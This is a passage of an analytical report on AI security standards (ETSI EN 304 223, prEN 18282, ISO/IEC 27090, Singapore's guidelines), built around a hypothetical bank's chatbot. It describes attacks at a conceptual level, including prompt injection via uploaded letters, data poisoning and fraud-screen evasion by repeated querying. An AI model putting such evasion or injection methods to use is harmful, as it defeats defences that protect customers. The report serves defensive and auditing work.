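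| 5.1.2-6: limit permissions | The bank | A list of permissions with a risk assessment | Whether the list matches the settings on the live systems |
| 5.1.2-7: examine outside providers | The bank | A due diligence report on the model's maker | Which questions the bank asked, and the answers |
| 5.1.3-2: pass on unresolved threats | The maker, then the bank | The maker's notice and the bank's notice to customers | Whether the bank passed on what it was told |
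| 5.2.2-5: prepare for incidents | The maker and the bank, each for its own systems | Incident and recovery plans, with test results | When each last tested its plans, and what happened |
| 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations | The bank | Test results for the model it bought | Which tests the bank ran, and the scores |
| 5.2.3-4: announce updates | The bank | A message to customers | Whether it went out before the update |

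An auditor could get the clearest answer on permissions. The assistant needs to read current interest rates but has no reason to change account records. If the auditor finds that it can change them, the bank has broken provision 5.1.2-6.

The evaluations are harder to judge. Suppose the bank re-runs the maker's tests and adds 100 attempts to make the assistant reveal another customer's details, and four of those attempts succeed. The bank has met provision 5.2.3-3 by running the tests, but ETSI doesn't say how many successful attacks would be too many, so the auditor has no threshold to compare the result with.

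Provision 5.1.3-2 covers threats that a Developer cannot resolve. The maker might tell the bank that a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter can still mislead the model. The bank can then include this threat in its threat modelling, and it has to tell its customers. It could put a notice beside the upload button advising them to confirm any payment details in the bank's app. ETSI recommends that such warnings describe the risk in detail, its potential impact and what to do about it.

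The 2024 draft required Developers to warn End-users as well as System Operators. Under the final text, customers using a bank's AI assistant depend on the bank to pass on the Developer's warning. This is practical because the Developer may have no contact with them. An auditor can compare the Developer's warning with the bank's, but will not see a threat that the Developer knew about and did not disclose. The warning may also be of limited use to customers, who can avoid the assistant but can't make it safer.

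The bank will still carry some risk after taking all these steps. The 2024 draft called for companies to "recognise and accept" that some risk would remain. The final wording, in provision 5.1.3-4, describes the risk as "higher", presumably than in ordinary software. ETSI recommends that organisations continuously monitor and review their systems according to their risk appetite.

Another provision, 5.1.3-1.3, lets System Operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when deciding which controls to apply. Together, the two provisions let the bank decide how much risk to accept. No provision requires a named manager to sign off on that decision, so an auditor might find every control in place but no record of who accepted the remaining risk.

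### The companion guide, TR 104 128

DSIT responded to the requests for more detail by commissioning an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), officials at DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. ETSI published its own version of the guide in May 2025 as TR 104 128.

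The guide takes the provisions one by one. For each, ETSI describes the related threats, suggests measures and lists further reading. It adapts the measures to four situations:

- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's language model
- a software company that trains a fraud detection system
- a technology company that develops a large model and sells access to it
- a small organisation that develops a language model for a specialised use, such as legal work, and releases it openly.

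The bank's assistant fits the first situation, and its fraud screen resembles the second. ETSI suggests that an organisation consider whether a task-specific algorithm would do the job with less risk before building a chatbot for simple tasks. If the chatbot connects to other systems, the organisation should ask what would happen if the chatbot used those connections in the wrong order. It could also show a security specialist the chatbot's full list of permissions and ask what harm those permissions could allow. For critical systems that must meet regulatory requirements, organisations should keep logs in storage that nobody can overwrite.

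ETSI also explains some of the standard's vaguer terms. "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously, for high-risk systems, to once a year, for low-risk ones. "Should" marks a recommendation, which organisations are expected to follow unless it is inappropriate, for example because of the type of model. Recommendations are therefore a little stronger in practice than the number of requirements alone would indicate.

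The advice is uneven. On tailoring training to staff roles, one set of measures describes the chatbot case and then recommends a "similar approach" for the other three cases. Small organisations are sensibly allowed some simpler options, such as recording their risk assessments on a wiki page instead of setting up a formal governance process. The measures are only examples, so a company can meet a provision in some other way. A separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers how to verify conformity.

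### No measurable level of resistance

When it announced TS 104 223, ETSI (2025) described the 72 provisions as "trackable", and most of them are. An auditor can see whether a company has a vulnerability disclosure policy or an inventory of its assets. Some provisions allow an exact check. For example, developers who share model components have to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes, so a bank that downloads a model can recalculate the hash to confirm that it has the file the maker released.

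None of the provisions sets a measurable level of resistance to attack. The closest is 5.1.2-2, which requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Read literally, this demands more than anyone can deliver, since ETSI itself admits that risk will remain. But the provision does not specify which attacks, how many attempts or what failure rate is acceptable, so a looser reading would allow almost any result.

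In the guide, ETSI interprets this provision as a call for threat modelling, documented controls and test cases, which are again processes. Two banks could carry out all of them and both claim conformity, even if an attack succeeded once in 1,000 attempts against one bank's assistant and once in three against the other's.

DSIT chose this approach deliberately because the UK government wanted principles that companies could apply flexibly, that could change as the field developed, and that would place less of a burden on companies. The standard is also too broad for a single threshold to be practical. A missed fraud is a different kind of failure from a rude chatbot reply, and a hospital can tolerate fewer errors than a shop.

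A numerical threshold could also make a company seem safer than it is. New attacks often defeated the defences in ETSI's early mitigation report, so a company might pass a fixed test in January and be vulnerable by March. Processes such as keeping an inventory and testing a recovery plan remain useful even when an attack succeeds, because they help the company find and repair the damage.

These are good reasons not to set one threshold for everyone, but they don't explain why ETSI didn't require each organisation to write down its own threshold before testing and then record whether the system met it. That rule would have worked for a fraud screen as well as a chatbot, and it would have given auditors a result to examine. Conformity with the current standard is fair evidence that an organisation manages security carefully, but weak evidence that its system would resist a capable attacker.

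### Adoption and cost

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and to withdraw any national standards that conflicted with it. Slovenia published its version on 6 January 2026. These steps are routine for any European Standard, so they are weak evidence of how many companies follow this one.

DSIT said in 2024 that it intended to monitor how many organisations took up the code and whether it worked. The final code and the government's response give no date for any results. The government also commissioned a study of the British market, which found a significant number of AI security services that correspond to parts of the code. Companies can buy help with those parts, but the finding doesn't show how many do.

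In January 2026, the public-sector news site wired-gov reported that the UK would soon update its code to match the European Standard. By May 2026, the code's web page still showed only its original publication date. The provisions are nearly identical, so the main inconvenience for companies is working with two numbering schemes. For example, the duty to pass on unresolved threats is 3.2 in the UK code and 5.1.3-2 in the European Standard.

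Little is known about the cost of meeting the requirements. DSIT asked organisations whether the requirements would have financial or other implications for them, and 62% of the 65 that answered said yes. Of these, 35 gave further details, but very few supplied figures. Some expected trouble finding people with the right skills. The UK government replied that the damage from a successful attack would outweigh the cost of good security, but it gave no estimate of either.

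Cost would matter more if the code became compulsory, which some respondents wanted. techUK pointed to the UK's earlier voluntary code for internet-connected consumer products, which the government turned into law after too few companies followed it, a process that took about eight years.

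## Checking conformity, and the link to the EU AI Act

When a company claims to meet EN 304 223, it may be the only one that has checked. *Conformity assessment* means demonstrating that a product, process or organisation fulfils specified requirements. A company can do this through internal controls or bring in a third party, according to DEKRA, a German testing and certification company. ETSI leaves that choice open in EN 304 223, so how much a claim of conformity means depends largely on what the checker looks for.

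### TS 104 216 and its status

ETSI meant TS 104 216 to answer that question. In the standard, ETSI describes it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions, but lists it only as an informative reference, so following it is optional.

TS 104 216 has lagged behind EN 304 223, the standard it supports. In January 2026, a month after ETSI adopted EN 304 223, wired-gov reported that TS 104 216 was still in development. It was probably still a draft in mid-2026, because ETSI's committee page did not show it among the four newest publications, although a list of four titles is weak evidence. Until ETSI publishes it, auditors have no official list of evidence to ask for and no official interpretation of words such as "proportionate". They can use the companion guide, TR 104 128, but its measures are only examples.

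In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced a more general specification that may help. TS 104 008 describes a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment. ETSI reasons that a one-off audit soon goes out of date when developers keep updating and retraining a system. The bank from the earlier example could use such a method to check every night that its assistant still cannot change account records. But someone would first have to turn each provision of EN 304 223 into a condition that a program can check.

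An auditor could base the tests themselves on another ETSI committee's February 2025 methodology for testing machine learning systems. KIOS, a Cypriot research centre, lists it in *certification and evaluation*, a table of AI standards.

### A pass and a fail under one provision

Provision 5.2.2-3 illustrates how much an auditor can check without TS 104 216. It requires Developers to create dedicated environments for developing and tuning models. Technical controls must separate these environments and limit each user to the access they need. Non-public training data may be present only in the training and development environments. The provision applies to the bank because it fine-tuned its assistant on customer chats.

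The auditor could ask for a network diagram and a list of who has access, then search the bank's systems for copies of the fine-tuning file.

| What the auditor finds | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The file is only on the training servers, and only the engineers working on the model can open it | Pass | The environments are separate and access is limited |
| A written policy forbids copying the file elsewhere, but no software enforces it | Fail | ETSI requires technical controls |
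| A copy is on the server that runs the live assistant | Fail | Non-public training data is outside the permitted environments |
| An engineer who left the project can still open the file | Fail | The engineer has more access than the job requires |
| The original chats are still in the bank's customer records | Unclear | The same text is both a business record and training data |

Read literally, the provision would require the bank to remove the original chats from its customer records, which it can hardly do. A sensible auditor would count only the prepared fine-tuning file as training data and pass the bank. A stricter one could disagree, so ETSI should clarify in TS 104 216 whether the original chats also count.

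### "Proportionate" and "appropriate"

Some provisions give the auditor much less to check against because they rely on the words "proportionate" or "appropriate", which ETSI does not define. Provision 5.2.1-4.2 requires Developers whose training data or model weights could be confidential to put "proportionate protections" in place. Provision 5.2.2-1 requires Developers and System Operators to identify "appropriate measures" to secure their models and data.

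Suppose the bank encrypts its fine-tuned model and lets ten people open it. One auditor might be satisfied, while another might want special hardware because the model holds traces of customers' debts. Both could check whether the bank recorded what harm a theft would do, who might attempt one, and why it considered these protections sufficient. Without such a record, the bank will struggle to show that its protections are proportionate. But a well-written record can still contain a bad judgement, and the standard gives an auditor little basis for overruling it.

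### What national adoption means

National standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223, which remains voluntary for companies. These bodies also had to withdraw conflicting standards, so a company selling in several countries does not face contradictory baselines.

EN 304 223 also gives no presumption of conformity with EU law. Its entry in the Estonian catalogue, where it has been valid since 31 December 2025, has "None" under "Directives or regulations". A harmonised standard needs a request from the European Commission, and the foreword to EN 304 223 mentions none. *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* (Mueck, 2026), by the chair of the ETSI Board, divides ETSI's work into documents that support European policy, including harmonised standards, and documents for global use. It gives EN 304 223 as an example of the second group.

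EN 304 223 connects its roles to those in the EU AI Act. A Developer can be a "provider" under the Act, and a System Operator can be a "deployer", or a provider if it changes the system. This helps companies work out which legal duties might apply to them. They can also show a regulator the records they kept for the standard, but the regulator does not have to accept those records as proof that a system meets the Act.

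### Article 15 of the AI Act

Many of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

Its fifth paragraph covers security. High-risk systems have to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

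- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which here means tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

Prompt injection is not on the list. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before the term came into use. A regulator could treat a prompt injection as an input designed to cause a mistake, but a provider cannot be certain from the text that it would.

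The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk if it only answers customers' questions. Its fraud screen probably isn't either, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its entry on creditworthiness. A model that decided which customers get a loan would be high-risk. Even if that model met every requirement of EN 304 223, the bank would still have to show separately that the model met Article 15.

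The duties for systems like the loan model were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as toys.

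### The CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC are the EU's other two official standards organisations, and they received the Commission's request for standards under the AI Act. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard for Article 15(5) ("pr" marks a draft). The draft text, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026.

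The committee organised its main chapter around the attacks in Article 15. Most of these attacks have separate sections on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control (limiting the consequences of an attack). To guard against poisoning of its loan model, for example, the bank could vet its data sources and watch for unexplained changes in approvals. After an attack, it could suspend the model and retrain it on clean records. As a control, it could cap the size of loans the model can approve alone.

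| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system intended for use | High-risk systems, with others optional |
| Organised by | Phase of the lifecycle | Steps from identifying threats to testing, with measures grouped by attack |
| Ordinary IT security | Included | Left to other standards |
| Deciding whether a measure is good enough | Mostly left to the company | The committee promises "objective criteria" |
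| Commission request | None mentioned | Yes |
| Length | 16 pages | More than 50 pages |

The "objective criteria" could be the most important difference. JTC 21's chapter on testing has sections on poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, red teaming and acceptance criteria. EN 304 223 has no equivalent to the section on acceptance criteria. The criteria may still leave providers considerable freedom. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The committee also acknowledges that no provider can eliminate every risk.

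JTC 21 leaves ordinary IT security to other standards, so a provider could follow prEN 18282 closely and still have its model stolen from a badly protected server. EN 304 223 also covers access control and infrastructure, but in less detail than a dedicated security standard would.

The two documents also define data poisoning differently. ETSI's definition covers only malicious data in training datasets, whereas JTC 21's also includes data that a system retrieves while running. If an attacker planted a false interest rate in the bank's document store, that would be data poisoning under prEN 18282 but not under EN 304 223.

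The draft gives less space to attacks on language models than to older kinds of attack. JTC 21 defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but all threats to generative AI share one section of about a page, while data poisoning has five sections. The definition of an adversarial example still depends on a "small perturbation" of a normal input, so it fits prompt injection no better than ETSI's early reports did.

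### When prEN 18282 could take effect

The draft's public enquiry stage began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 given in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's standards had already adopted two decisions to support JTC 21's work on the AI Act.

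National bodies collected comments until July 2026. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a page from Lithuania's standards body, LSD, lists the next steps as closing the enquiry and submitting the draft to a formal vote. iTeh Standards forecast a publication date of 12 January 2027.

That forecast may be slightly optimistic. JTC 21's quality management standard, EN 18286, entered its public enquiry at the end of October 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the standard's publication date as 4 August 2026. If prEN 18282 also took about nine months from enquiry to publication, it would appear in February 2027.

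Providers would benefit only once the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal. If it does so in the first half of 2027, providers of systems for the listed uses will have at least five months before their duties begin. That may be enough to reorganise records, but it leaves little time to redesign and retest a model.

The drafting process has also drawn criticism. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how standards organisations develop harmonised AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). These standards matter even to people who will never buy or write one, such as an applicant whom a bank's loan model rejects.

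### Whether the two standards are being aligned

According to slides from ETSI (2024), its AI security committee sent JTC 21 a liaison statement, a formal message between standards groups, asking to collaborate. In May 2025, ETSI published a report mapping the AI Act onto ETSI's work programme to look for gaps (ETSI, 2025).

The standards themselves show less sign of alignment. Neither document has any normative references, so a company can conform to one without consulting the other. EN 304 223 cites no JTC 21 document, and JTC 21 adapted its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, not from ETSI's standard. A company with a high-risk system may therefore have to demonstrate its security separately under each standard, though it could reuse much of the evidence, including its threat model, asset inventory and test results.

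### Certification and procurement

There is little evidence that anyone certifies systems against EN 304 223. The catalogue page for the Slovenian edition of ETSI's standard has a "Get Certified" box naming BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV, three large certification companies. But the listings are sponsored, and the same box appears beside prEN 18282, which is still a draft.

Certification is further along for how organisations manage AI. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists two published international standards: ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that audit and certify those systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the bank has orderly procedures for AI, but not that its assistant meets EN 304 223. In July 2026 standards bodies were still developing ISO/IEC 42007, on conformity assessment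 schemes for AI systems, and prEN 18285, a European framework for assessing AI conformity.

Certification companies have a commercial reason to concentrate on standards connected to the Act. In July 2026 BSI held a webinar on the quality management standard, and *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) is a guide to how that standard relates to ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Under the Act, a high-risk system certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's security requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. EN 304 223 is not itself such a scheme.

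EN 304 223 itself provides the clearest support for using the standard in procurement. Under provision 5.1.2-7, a company that works with an outside provider *should* ensure that the provider follows the standard. The bank could require this in its contract with the model's maker, which would then be in breach if it did not comply. Since the provision is only a recommendation, the bank could also leave the requirement out. It is unclear how many private buyers use such clauses, or whether any public body requires conformity in its contracts.

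Mueck argues that conformity lets buyers rely on known design principles instead of a manufacturer's vaguely documented solution. A declaration of conformity alone would give the bank little of that benefit, because the bank would still have to trust the manufacturer's claims. It would learn more by asking for the latest security test results and the list of threats the manufacturer could not resolve.

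## ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on threats to AI systems

To judge its supplier's test results, the bank has to know which attacks the supplier should have tested for and how each one works. ETSI defines the main attacks in EN 304 223 but explains them only briefly. ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, covers the attacks one at a time. It is for organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI systems. The UK's national standards body, BSI, has already adopted it as *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

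ISO/IEC 27090 contains guidance and no requirements, so auditors cannot certify a company against it. If a model's maker advertises that it follows the standard, a bank using the model has only the maker's claim to rely on, and would still have to ask what the maker did about each attack.

### How the document is organised

The standard has three substantive clauses in its main text, followed by three annexes, according to the page *ISO/IEC 27090* on ISO27001security, a website about the ISO 27000 family of security standards.

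| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| Clause 5 | Application of information security |
| Clause 6 | Ways in which an AI system can be compromised |
| Clause 7 | Mitigations, and how they interact with threats and with each other |
| Annex A | Which assets each attack threatens, and at which lifecycle stage |
| Annex B | Conventional attacks in the forms they take against AI |
| Annex C | Federated learning |

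The standard covers at least a dozen attacks. Most have names familiar from NIST's vocabulary, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion and prompt injection. A less familiar one is *output injection*, in which harmful content in a model's answer attacks the program that receives it. For example, the assistant's reply might contain code that runs in a customer's browser.

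The bank could use a mapping like the one in Annex A to look up the attacks that threaten something it owns, such as its chat records. Annex B covers attacks that existed before AI but take a different form against AI systems. For instance, an ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic, but an attacker may need far fewer requests against a language model if each one requires a very long answer.

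In *federated learning*, the subject of Annex C, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Five banks, for example, could each train a shared fraud-detection model on their own customers' messages and send only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. No bank would see another's messages, but any bank could send changes that sabotage the shared model, and the changes can reveal something about the messages used to produce them.

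### Evasion, step by step

ISO and IEC give each attack about a page, which describes the attack, its consequences and how to detect and mitigate it. The bank could work through evasion of its fraud screen in the same order. It could find practical detail in the *AI Exchange*, a free guide from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Van der Veer reported in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025) that the AI Exchange project contributed its framework to ISO/IEC 27090.

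A fraudster who wants the screen to classify a message as routine can send many variants and watch which ones reach the assistant and which go to human staff. OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of the guide, puts the number of queries needed at thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many for one who knows everything about it. An attacker who can practise on a similar model may not need to query the bank's model at all.

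A fraudulent request therefore reaches the assistant without a human having looked at it. If the bank later retrains the screen on its own logs, those logs will include the message, labelled "routine", and the screen will learn to miss others like it.

To detect the attack, the bank can look for an account that sends a long series of similar messages, or for messages very unlike those in the training data. Neither method is reliable, because a fraudster who practised elsewhere leaves no such series and a good evasive message looks ordinary.

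One mitigation is to limit how often each customer can send a message. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours at one query per minute. The other rows of this table use the same calculation.

| Attacker | Queries needed | Time at one per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the model, one account | 10,000 | About 7 days |
| Knows nothing about the model, ten accounts | 10,000 | About 17 hours |
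| Knows the model fully, one account | 1,000 | About 17 hours |
| Practises on a similar model | None | The limit has no effect |

The limit therefore works only if accounts are hard to get. A bank already checks its customers' identities, so it is better placed than the owner of a free public chatbot. The last two rows also apply to someone who has stolen the fraud screen's parameters.

OWASP warns that rate limits may be impractical for real-time fraud detection, where a delay could do harm. The bank can make a customer wait a few seconds between chat messages, but it can't easily do the same with card payments. It can also withhold the model's confidence scores, which a fraudster could use to see whether a new wording had come closer to succeeding.

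ISO/IEC 27090 emphasizes detection, and ISO27001security objects that this may imply that controls cannot respond to an attack nobody has noticed. That is generally true of active responses, such as blocking an account, but not of passive ones. If a bank's payment software refuses transfers above £100, this limits the loss from an evasive message whether or not anyone notices the message.

### How one defence can weaken another

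Clause 7 deals with how a defence can change a system's exposure to attacks other than those it targets, and how two defences can interfere with each other. A simple list of attacks and defences would hide these effects. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on a software library for testing them, distinguishes the same two effects.

Adversarial training, for example, was one of the better defences against evasion in ETSI's early mitigation report, but *Amulet* notes that it can make a model more susceptible to privacy attacks and less fair.

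Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed existing research on such side effects and fitted the results into a framework based on the conjecture that overfitting and memorisation are the common cause. A model *overfits* when it performs much better on its training data than on new data. It *memorises* when it stores details of particular records instead of a general pattern. The researchers used the framework to predict two unexplored interactions, and their experiments supported both predictions.

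As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before adversarial training, the bank's fraud screen is on average 90% confident about messages in its training data and 87% confident about new ones. An attacker can learn little from a gap that small. Adversarial training teaches the model to give the same answer when someone slightly alters a training message, which may make it fit those particular messages more closely. If the averages become 95% and 75%, a score of 95% is a much stronger sign that a message was in the training data, and membership inference becomes easier.

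Two successful predictions are encouraging but limited support for a general theory. *Amulet* lists other factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, including model and dataset size, and says that a comprehensive evaluation is still missing. The bank therefore can't look up how much a given defence against evasion will reduce privacy, and has to rerun its membership inference tests after adding the defence.

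Some interactions are helpful. Withholding confidence scores hinders both membership inference and evasion. Access control makes rate limits more effective, because the bank can count messages per customer only if it knows who is sending them. Monitoring logs help the bank reconstruct an attack, but they also create another store of customers' messages that could be stolen. If monitoring blocks suspicious accounts automatically, it will also shut out some honest customers.

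### Beside ISO/IEC 27001, 27002 and 42001

Companies that buy ISO/IEC 27090 will often already use one of ISO and IEC's more general standards. Two of these set requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run part of its work. Auditors can certify an organisation against either.

| Document | What it contains | Can an organisation get a certificate? |
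|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Requirements for managing information security | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27002 | A catalogue of general security controls, with guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on attacks specific to AI | No |

Companies advertise certification to both ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. A software company announces in IT Business Net's *Finseo Achieves ISO 27001 Certification to Bring Enterprise-Ready Security* (2026) that an accredited body has certified how the company develops, operates and supports its platform. Another company announces certification of its AI management system in IT Business Net's *42Gears Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* (2026). Neither certificate shows how well a particular model resists evasion.

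OWASP's comparison of its own controls with the general standards gives a good idea of what they leave out:

- **Access control.** ISO/IEC 27002 fully covers the technical side of deciding who may use a model.
- **Monitoring.** ISO/IEC 27002 covers logging and monitoring but gives no details of the patterns that attacks on AI produce. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the subject too, at a high level of abstraction.
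- **Rate limits.** ISO/IEC 27002 has no control for limiting queries in order to slow down an attacker's experiments.

ISO/IEC 27090 adds information about attacks on AI systems to the risk assessment that ISO/IEC 27001 already requires. A bank certified to ISO/IEC 27001, for example, can use ISO/IEC 27090 as a list of threats when it assesses its security risks and chooses controls, and its auditor can then ask what it decided about each threat. Organisations cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 27090, so this is probably the most practical way for it to affect an audit.

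An earlier report, *ISO/IEC TR 27563:2023* (2023), listed in SCC's Canadian standards catalogue, focuses on uses of AI instead of attacks. It describes best practices for assessing security and privacy in AI use cases, particularly those in another ISO/IEC report, TR 24030. For each use case, an assessor considers concerns, risks, controls, assurance and plans. The report treats security and privacy separately because the two analyses can differ, and ISO and IEC also cover privacy in a separate document, ISO/IEC 27091. This separation makes each subject easier to follow, but a team that reads only about evasion could overlook how adversarial training affects privacy.

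ISO/IEC 27090 has no special standing under the EU's AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on seven draft European standards for the Act and four supporting ones, and ISO/IEC 27090 is not among them. OWASP says its *AI Exchange* shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft European security standard, so a company that follows the international guidance may find much of the European draft familiar. However, following that guidance creates no legal presumption that the company complies with the Act.

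### Four years in a fast field

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022. National bodies had until 21 March 2024 to comment on the committee draft, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090* (2024). In Germany, the public could comment on the next draft until 9 July 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025). The final draft reached its formal approval stage in March 2026, based on the date in ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), and the standard was published seven months later.

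ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* criticizes this process as tedious and risky. ETSI took only nineteen months to get from the UK's draft code to a European Standard, although it started from a finished national text. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda, argues that security requirements should be in place before vulnerable systems are widely deployed. ISO and IEC were too late to do this for language models, which companies had been building into products for years by October 2026.

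The same critic also defends ISO, pointing out that risks and controls in this field change daily, while ISO needs three years or more to produce a standard and keeps improving it after release. Some of the contents have also stayed relevant, such as poisoning and evasion, which ETSI was already writing about in 2020. The committee also included prompt injection, which was new when the project began. But if each revision takes another three years, later improvements will be of little help to a company facing a new attack, whereas OWASP can update its guide at any time.

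### The price of the text

DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the final draft from €233.60. The 2025 draft cost about a third of that and had 46 pages, according to DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025-04* (2025). Other documents in the family are sold separately. ISO (2026) charges 67 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 27000, which only gives an overview of the family.

These prices matter little to a bank, but more to a small developer who needs several standards, and to researchers or members of the public who want to check whether the advice is good. ETSI's standards and NIST's taxonomy are free.

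Much of the knowledge behind ISO/IEC 27090 is available for free. OWASP's free guide has 383 pages, about eight times as many as the standard's 2025 draft, and its publishers keep revising it. Buyers of the standard get a shorter selection that national bodies have agreed on. That agreement is useful when a bank and its supplier in another country need a common reference for a contract, but a small company that wants to protect a model could reasonably start with OWASP's guide.

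### Accidents and insiders

ISO27001security's main objection is that ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries. It largely disregards threats from insiders at organisations that develop or use AI, and accidents such as design flaws, bugs and power problems. It also covers attacks from the system owner's point of view, with less attention to harm to users and third parties.

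The draft scope sounded wider than the published one. ANSI's entry for the 2025 draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025* (2025), refers to "security threats and failures" in AI systems, while the published scope refers to threats and compromises "specific to" AI systems. In 2025, ISO27001security asked whether a "security failure" meant a vulnerability, a control that did not work, an incident, or something else. The new wording is clearer and probably closer to what the committee had already been writing, since ISO27001security found that the earlier drafts also focused on deliberate attacks.

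Other standards arguably already cover the threats that ISO/IEC 27090 leaves out. ISO says in its summary that established cybersecurity practices remain essential, and an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 should already have plans for a power cut or a dishonest employee. This argument is convincing for power cuts, because they have little to do with AI specifically.

The case for relying on general controls is less convincing for insiders. OWASP points out that an insider can misuse legitimate access to attack a system through the model itself, which general controls may miss. For example, an employee who labels training messages for the fraud screen could mark a friend's messages as routine. A generic check on access rights would not detect this, because the employee opened only files they were allowed to open.

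Accidents can also look much like attacks. If an employee mislabels 500 fraudulent messages, the screen learns the same error as it would from deliberate poisoning. Some defences, such as checking a sample of the labels, work in both cases, so a company that follows advice on attackers will also prevent some accidents. But a company that looks only for attackers may stop investigating once it has ruled them out. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that standards account for unintentional harm from errors and failures as well as intentional threats, which would avoid this gap.

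Despite its criticisms, ISO27001security called the document timely in *AI security standard at FDIS* (February 2026) and hoped it would prompt organisations to think carefully about the risks of their own AI use and deal with the most significant ones first.

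## National guidance in the Asia-Pacific region

Singapore published its main guidance on AI security in October 2024, two years before ISO/IEC 27090 appeared. Australia and Japan have since written their own, and India has rules on bills of materials and incident reporting. South Korea has signed guidance led by other countries. These governments borrow freely from British and American work, but their guidance differs in its audience and in how binding it is.

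### Singapore's Guidelines and Companion Guide

The *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) contain short principles for system owners, the organisations that adopt AI systems or are considering it. Their Companion Guide is a longer catalogue of controls to choose from. In *Securing AI systems*, Loh (2025), the CSA's lead consultant for AI security, counted 14 principles and 51 controls, and said the controls were for decision makers, developers and security teams.

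The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) are two voluntary documents. The agency wrote the Companion Guide with AI and security practitioners, and the guide cites OWASP's lists of the top ten risks and MITRE ATLAS, a public database of techniques for attacking AI, among its sources. According to Global Compliance News, the agency took comments on the drafts until 15 September 2024. It published the final texts a month later.

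The agency promises to update both documents, but Loh calls the principles "evergreen", so most changes should be to the catalogue. This is sensible in a fast-moving field, because the agency can respond to a new attack without revising the text that senior managers have read and agreed to. It also lets a company say it follows the Guidelines without having used any of the 51 controls.

The CSA sorts the principles into five stages. The last column applies one principle from each stage to the bank's assistant.

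| Stage | Principles | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Raise awareness of security risks; assess the risks | Train senior managers as well as developers |
| Development | Secure the supply chain; weigh security when choosing a model; track and protect assets; secure the development environment | Ask whether a simpler model would be harder to manipulate |
| Deployment | Secure the infrastructure; prepare for incidents; release responsibly | Test the assistant before customers can use it |
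| Operations and maintenance | Monitor inputs; monitor outputs and behaviour; manage updates; take reports of vulnerabilities | Keep its own log of what customers type |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models properly | Destroy old copies of the fine-tuned model |

The lifecycle stages in Singapore's guidance are almost identical to those in EN 304 223. Singapore included the end-of-life stage three months before the UK added it to its code.

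In its principle on inputs, the CSA warns that outside providers might not log prompts, for privacy reasons. Many buyers probably assume that providers keep these logs. A bank that relied on the model's maker for them could find after an attack that there were none.

### The four steps

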